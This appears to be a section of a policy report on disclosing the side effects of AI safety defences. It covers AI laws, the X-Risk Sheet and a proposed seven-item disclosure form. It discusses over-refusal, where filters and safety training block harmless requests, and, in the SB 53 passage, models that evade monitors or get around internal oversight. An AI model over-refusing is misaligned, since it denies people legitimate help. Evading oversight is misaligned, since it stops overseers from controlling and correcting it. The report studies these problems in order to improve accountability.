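Over-refusal fits the code less easily, because the code is about "systemic" risks such as biological weapons and loss of control. A biologist who can't get a question answered is far from that kind of risk. The public may also see very little, since companies need to publish only a summary, and only when this helps to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can remove anything that would weaken a safeguard or reveal commercial secrets.

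Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed the code, while Meta refused. Signing is voluntary, and breaking the code isn't an offence in itself. But companies use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which binds them whether or not they sign. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them for breaching the Act or for answering its requests for information with incorrect or misleading information.

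California's SB 53 (2025) places its main duties on companies that train very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including how they use outsiders to assess whether their mitigations work. With each new model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and the results. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A filter that blocks harmless questions does far less harm than that, but a safeguard that taught a model to evade its monitors could be relevant, because the framework must cover models that get around oversight inside the company.

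The law allows a company to redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The company must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. That gives readers something similar to what METR negotiated for its November review. But the law doesn't require any outsider to compare the redacted version with the full text. It protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers, and they may be the only people who can tell that a redaction is hiding a problem.

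SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the company manages it, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. Only the state's attorney general can seek a fine. A company that knowingly exaggerated how well its filter stops requests about nerve agents could be fined, but one that had reasonably failed to notice a gap in the filter probably would not be. A company that never counted how often it refused harmless requests would have made no statement about those refusals that could be false.

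New York legislators amended the RAISE Act in 2026 to follow California's law closely, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. This could lead developers to report failures sooner, but they still wouldn't have to report side effects less serious than a catastrophe.

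On 3 December 2026 the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The agreement implements a voluntary accord they signed in September. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due on 31 January, so the companies must choose auditors before they know the standards. An auditor with access to a filter's logs could take a random sample of blocked requests and estimate how many were harmless, probably within a few days. Whether this happens will depend on what the standards require and what the companies will pay for.

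## What a disclosure for a defence should contain

Conference rules and AI laws mostly let authors and developers choose which harms of a defence to report. A fixed list of questions would make omissions easier to see. The most detailed such list is about existential risk and has no questions about side effects such as leaks of training data. A list of seven items drawn from several sources would cover more, but some answers would be hard to check and a few shouldn't be public.

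### The X-Risk Sheet

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) warns that safety research can backfire, for instance when a method raises a model's general ability along with its safety score. The paper provides a questionnaire, the X-Risk Sheet, for authors to attach to their safety papers. An x-risk, or existential risk, could permanently damage humanity's prospects.

The sheet has 15 questions, of which seven need written answers and eight are tick boxes. The first eight cover how the work might lower existential risk and how well it would hold up. One of them, for example, is whether the method costs so much performance that competing developers would drop it. The next six are about capabilities:

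9. How does the work improve safety more than general capabilities?
10. What is one way it could hasten general capabilities or existential risks?
11. Does it make progress on tasks that usually count as capabilities research?
12. Does it help with general goals such as reasoning, planning, efficiency or helpfulness?
13. Among people, does general cognitive ability or education strongly predict this skill?
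14. Does it advance safety by advancing other capabilities or the study of AI?

Question 10 is the most useful for reporting harm, because an author has to name a danger instead of answering yes or no. Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in the sheet for five papers as examples. For a method that finds backdoors in models, they answered that militaries might trust AI more and so build more weapons with it. For a method that detects unusual events, they answered that it could entrench totalitarian regimes. Both harms come from defences that work as intended. But for a proof about why AI systems might seek power, they wrote only "N/A".

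Adversarial training is another of the five examples. The answers about it mention its lower accuracy on ordinary inputs and the much greater computation it needs for training, but not the privacy leak that Song and colleagues had measured in 2019 or the gaps between classes that Xu and colleagues had measured in 2020. None of the 15 questions would have prompted a mention of either harm.

An empty tick box is hard to interpret because it can mean "no", "not applicable" or "too little to matter". In an example about a set of text games that test whether AI agents behave morally, Hendrycks and Mazeika disclosed that the work included speeding up a popular software library, which helps capabilities research. They left the box for question 12 empty because other tools already gave similar speedups. They explained this under the last question, so readers can see why and may disagree.

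In the same paper they recommend measuring both safety and general ability to see which one the method improves, which is more informative than ticking a box. Similarly, Ren and colleagues later asked researchers who introduce a safety test to report how closely its scores track general ability.

### Papers that used the sheet

At least six papers from June 2022 to March 2024 included an X-Risk Sheet, and later uses are hard to find. Hendrycks co-wrote four of them, so there is little sign that the form spread far beyond his collaborators.

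Some of the answers to question 10 are good, and two identify risks that an ordinary impact statement about misuse would probably have missed. *HarmBench* (2024), a standard test of how well models resist attempts to get harmful answers, warns that more reliable AI would give companies a stronger reason to let it act autonomously. *Representation Engineering* (2023), which presents a way to read and steer a model's internal states, raises the possibility that people will worry less about deceptive AI and that developers or countries will race harder as a result.

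Other answers are weaker. *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem* (2023) mentions that "bad actors" could use its ideas to steer AI towards a very bad goal, which is true of much research. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) answers "Not applicable" to the question about direct effects on existential risk, but explains that its tests can detect an unsafe system without showing how to build a safe one.

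The sheet in *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022) shows how easily an author can claim a benefit. Better forecasts could improve leaders' decisions, which could make conflict less likely, which could slow the development of AI weapons. An author could construct a chain like this for almost any paper. Hendrycks and Mazeika allow indirect effects because accidents in complex systems usually have many interacting causes, but claims about indirect effects are very hard to refute.

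### A catalogue of safeguards and their risks

The 2024 catalogue by Gipiškis and colleagues covers more ordinary harms. It lists sources of risk in general-purpose AI and measures for managing them, in short entries that people writing safety standards can copy freely. For some safeguards, though not all, it also lists what can go wrong:

| Safeguard | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Resistance to attack on new data falls as training continues ("robust overfitting") |
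| Robustness certificates | Attackers use them to find changes just outside the certified region |
| Safety training | The model refuses safe requests that partly resemble harmful ones |
| Using one AI model to grade another | The grader favours longer answers or its own writing |
| Explanations of a model's answers | They help attackers, or give users false confidence |
| Outside audits | The auditor has a conflict of interest, or can't publish what it finds |

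The catalogue's coverage is uneven. The entry on differential privacy doesn't mention that it can reduce accuracy for small groups, and the entries on adversarial training don't mention the privacy leak. Gipiškis and colleagues warn that the catalogue isn't exhaustive, and they don't rank the risks or estimate their size. A developer could use it to decide what to test, but would still have to run the tests.

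They label some measures, including robustness certificates, "experimental", which means that a method is still at the research stage or that its exact drawbacks aren't well known. The label is helpful because without it a reader could easily assume that a measure with no listed risks is safe.

### How to word a guarantee

A developer who has done the tests can still mislead people by describing the results badly. Cullen and colleagues advise researchers to present a certificate as a limited assurance that holds for a particular threat model, size of change and kind of data, so that users don't mistake certificates for "blanket protections".

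A vendor could call the ImageNet model that Cohen and colleagues certified "certified robust". Under this advice, the vendor would instead write something like: "On 49% of photos similar to our test set, the model is right and stays right under any change of straight-line length up to 0.5. This does not cover rotated photos or tampered training data."

Most buyers still wouldn't know whether a radius of 0.5 is large. Cullen and colleagues point out that a radius of 2 might include all the other examples in one dataset and none in another. The vendor could add how small a change in brightness a radius of 0.5 allows when spread over a whole photo. Cullen and colleagues also want researchers to report how much computing time and memory a certificate needs, and how easily the work can be split between processors.

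Cullen and colleagues argue that managers and customers without expertise in certificates may take the word "guarantee" literally. This is their reply to the objection that certificates are still a research tool, used by experts who know their limits. They want research on how people understand certificates, similar to the work that has begun on how people understand the guarantees of differential privacy.

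### Seven items

*Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (2023) presents a form for describing one risk of a language model at a time, including who may be affected, how, and what has to happen before the harm occurs. Waheed and colleagues looked at 11 software libraries for testing models and built Amulet because none of them could measure how a defence against one risk affects unrelated ones.

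The list below combines ideas from these sources with Nasr and colleagues' tests of language-model defences. The combination is new to this report, and nobody has tried it.

| Item | What the author answers | Source of the idea |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat model | Which attacks does the defence cover, up to what size and on what data? Which does it leave out? | Cullen and colleagues |
| 2. Adaptive tests | Who attacked it knowing how it works, for how long, and how often did they succeed? | Nasr and colleagues |
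| 3. Information revealed | What can an attacker learn from the defence's output? | Gipiškis and colleagues, on certificates |
| 4. Side effects | How do privacy, accuracy for each group, refusals and general ability compare with and without it? | Waheed and colleagues; Hendrycks and Mazeika on general ability |
| 5. People made worse off | Who could be harmed, how, and under what conditions? | *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* |
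| 6. Changes in use | Who might use the system more, or for riskier tasks, because of the defence? | Question 10 of the X-Risk Sheet, as answered in *HarmBench* |
| 7. Contact | Whom should people tell when it fails, and who will warn other users? | Gipiškis and colleagues, on reporting flaws |

Here is how a developer might fill in the disclosure for an imaginary classifier that uses randomised smoothing and sorts photos of skin marks into "harmless" and "see a doctor". All the figures are invented.

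1. **Threat model.** Covers changes of straight-line length up to 0.5, for 62% of 5,000 test photos from two clinics. Doesn't cover rotated or relit photos, marks drawn on the skin, or tampered training data. A certified answer can be wrong.
2. **Adaptive tests.** Two outside testers with full access spent ten days on 500 photos. They changed the answer for 93%, with a median change of 1.3. Nobody tested drawn marks.
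3. **Information revealed.** Patients see only the label. Clinics also see the radius. Abstentions (4% of photos) show that a photo is near a boundary.
4. **Side effects.** Compared with the same network without smoothing, accuracy fell from 91% to 84% overall, and from 88% to 76% on dark skin. Membership guesses were right 54% of the time for both versions. Each photo takes 90 seconds instead of one. Copying of the model: not tested.
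5. **People made worse off.** Patients with dark skin, who get more wrong answers.
6. **Changes in use.** Clinics may stop having a nurse check certified answers, or may accept photos taken at home, which the tests didn't include.
7. **Contact.** The developer's security desk, which will warn every clinic within two days.

A brochure that said "certified for 62% of photos" would be accurate, but a clinic reading it wouldn't learn about the 12-point loss on dark skin. The form is only a little longer than the average NeurIPS impact statement of 2020. Most of the work is in the measurements for items 2 and 4.

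### Which answers could be public

A full answer to item 2 could contain a working attack. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) provides a precedent for handling this. It presents a test of models' dangerous knowledge and a way to remove that knowledge. Its X-Risk Sheet concedes that the test could be a "roadmap for malicious use", and the test's makers removed sensitive information from it before publication.

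Most of the seven answers can be split in a similar way:

| Item | Public | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Everything | Nothing |
| Adaptive tests | Kinds of attack, effort and success rates | Working attacks: reviewers, and whoever can fix the defence |
| Information revealed | What each kind of user can see | Radii and class shares for individual answers: trusted deployers |
| Side effects | Results overall and for each group | Records needed to repeat the tests: reviewers |
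| People made worse off | Everything except names | Details of individual cases: reviewers |
| Changes in use | Expected changes in general | Particular customers' plans: the deployer and reviewers |
| Contact | Everything | Nothing |

The restriction on radii follows the advice of Cullen and colleagues.

Publishing the threat model is more debatable, since a list of attacks that a defence doesn't cover shows attackers which ones to try. But an attacker who reads that a classifier uses smoothing can work out most of the list, or try a few drawn marks. Deployers need the list to choose other protections, and a researcher who makes a method freely available can't send the list privately to deployers they don't know about.

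Withholding material also lets developers hide embarrassing results. They could be required to state publicly what kind of material they withheld and why, as California's law already requires for redactions. A reviewer with access to everything could then check whether the public answers summarise it fairly.

### Uses that authors can't foresee

A researcher who develops a general method can describe its side effects but may have no idea who will use it. Their answers to items 5 and 6 can only be guesses, which may be as broad as the one about countries racing harder.

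Gipiškis and colleagues observe that deployers often understand their own use better and can more easily predict how a system might fail or be misused in it. The author could therefore complete items 1 to 4, state which uses the tests covered, and make a first attempt at the rest. Each deployer would then redo items 5 and 6 for its own setting. In the example, the clinic knows that it plans to accept photos from home, but the developer might not.

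That works less well when the deployer causes the harm. A police force that hardens its face recogniser against masks is unlikely to list protesters among the people made worse off. Other people need to be able to add to the answer, which is a good reason to keep item 5 public.

### Answers that nobody checks

Researchers will probably write whatever causes the least trouble if they fill in a form just before a deadline and the reader only checks that it is complete. A form can make things worse if people feel pressed to claim safety benefits they don't believe in. This is especially likely with the X-Risk Sheet, which begins with a question about how the work reduces existential risk. The seven items leave out benefits, which authors already describe at length.

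Even an unchecked answer has some value, because a critic can quote it and show that it is wrong. This is harder with a claim made only in conversation with a funder. But an unchecked answer is only useful in this way if the paper has critics, and most papers have few.

The numerical answers are the easiest to check. If an author misstates two of the ten figures on a form, a reviewer who repeats one test at random has a 20% chance of finding an error, and one who repeats three has a 53% chance. Amulet provides default settings for many of these tests on common image datasets. Anyone can check item 7 by sending a message and seeing whether a person replies. Item 6 is a forecast, so nobody can check it in advance, but a deployer can compare it with actual use a year later.

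The form must accept "not tested" as an answer separate from "no effect". Otherwise it will have the same problem as the empty boxes on the X-Risk Sheet.

### Candid authors and silent ones

The form wouldn't stop reviewers from penalising candour. For example, they might mark down a team that reports a 12-point loss of accuracy on dark skin and favour a second team that has almost the same defence but never measured the loss.

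Prizes are one possible remedy. *NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022* offered $50,000 for papers that explained well how they related to existential risk, the same amount it offered for the best papers. That rewards authors for discussing risk, but not necessarily for finding a fault in their own method. A prize for the best measurement of a harm in the author's own defence would reward that more directly.

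Requiring the disclosure form from every paper that claims a defence works would help more, because a team that skipped a test would have to write "not tested" where another team reported a number. Reviewers would also need to treat the missing number as a weakness.

Buyers such as clinics could apply the same pressure by assuming the worst about every missing answer. A developer whose defence had a moderate side effect would then do better to report it than to leave a gap. But this would be hard on small university teams, which may lack the data or computing time for every test. Conferences could require from everyone only the measurements that need little of either, such as accuracy for each class, and leave the rest to companies that sell the defence.
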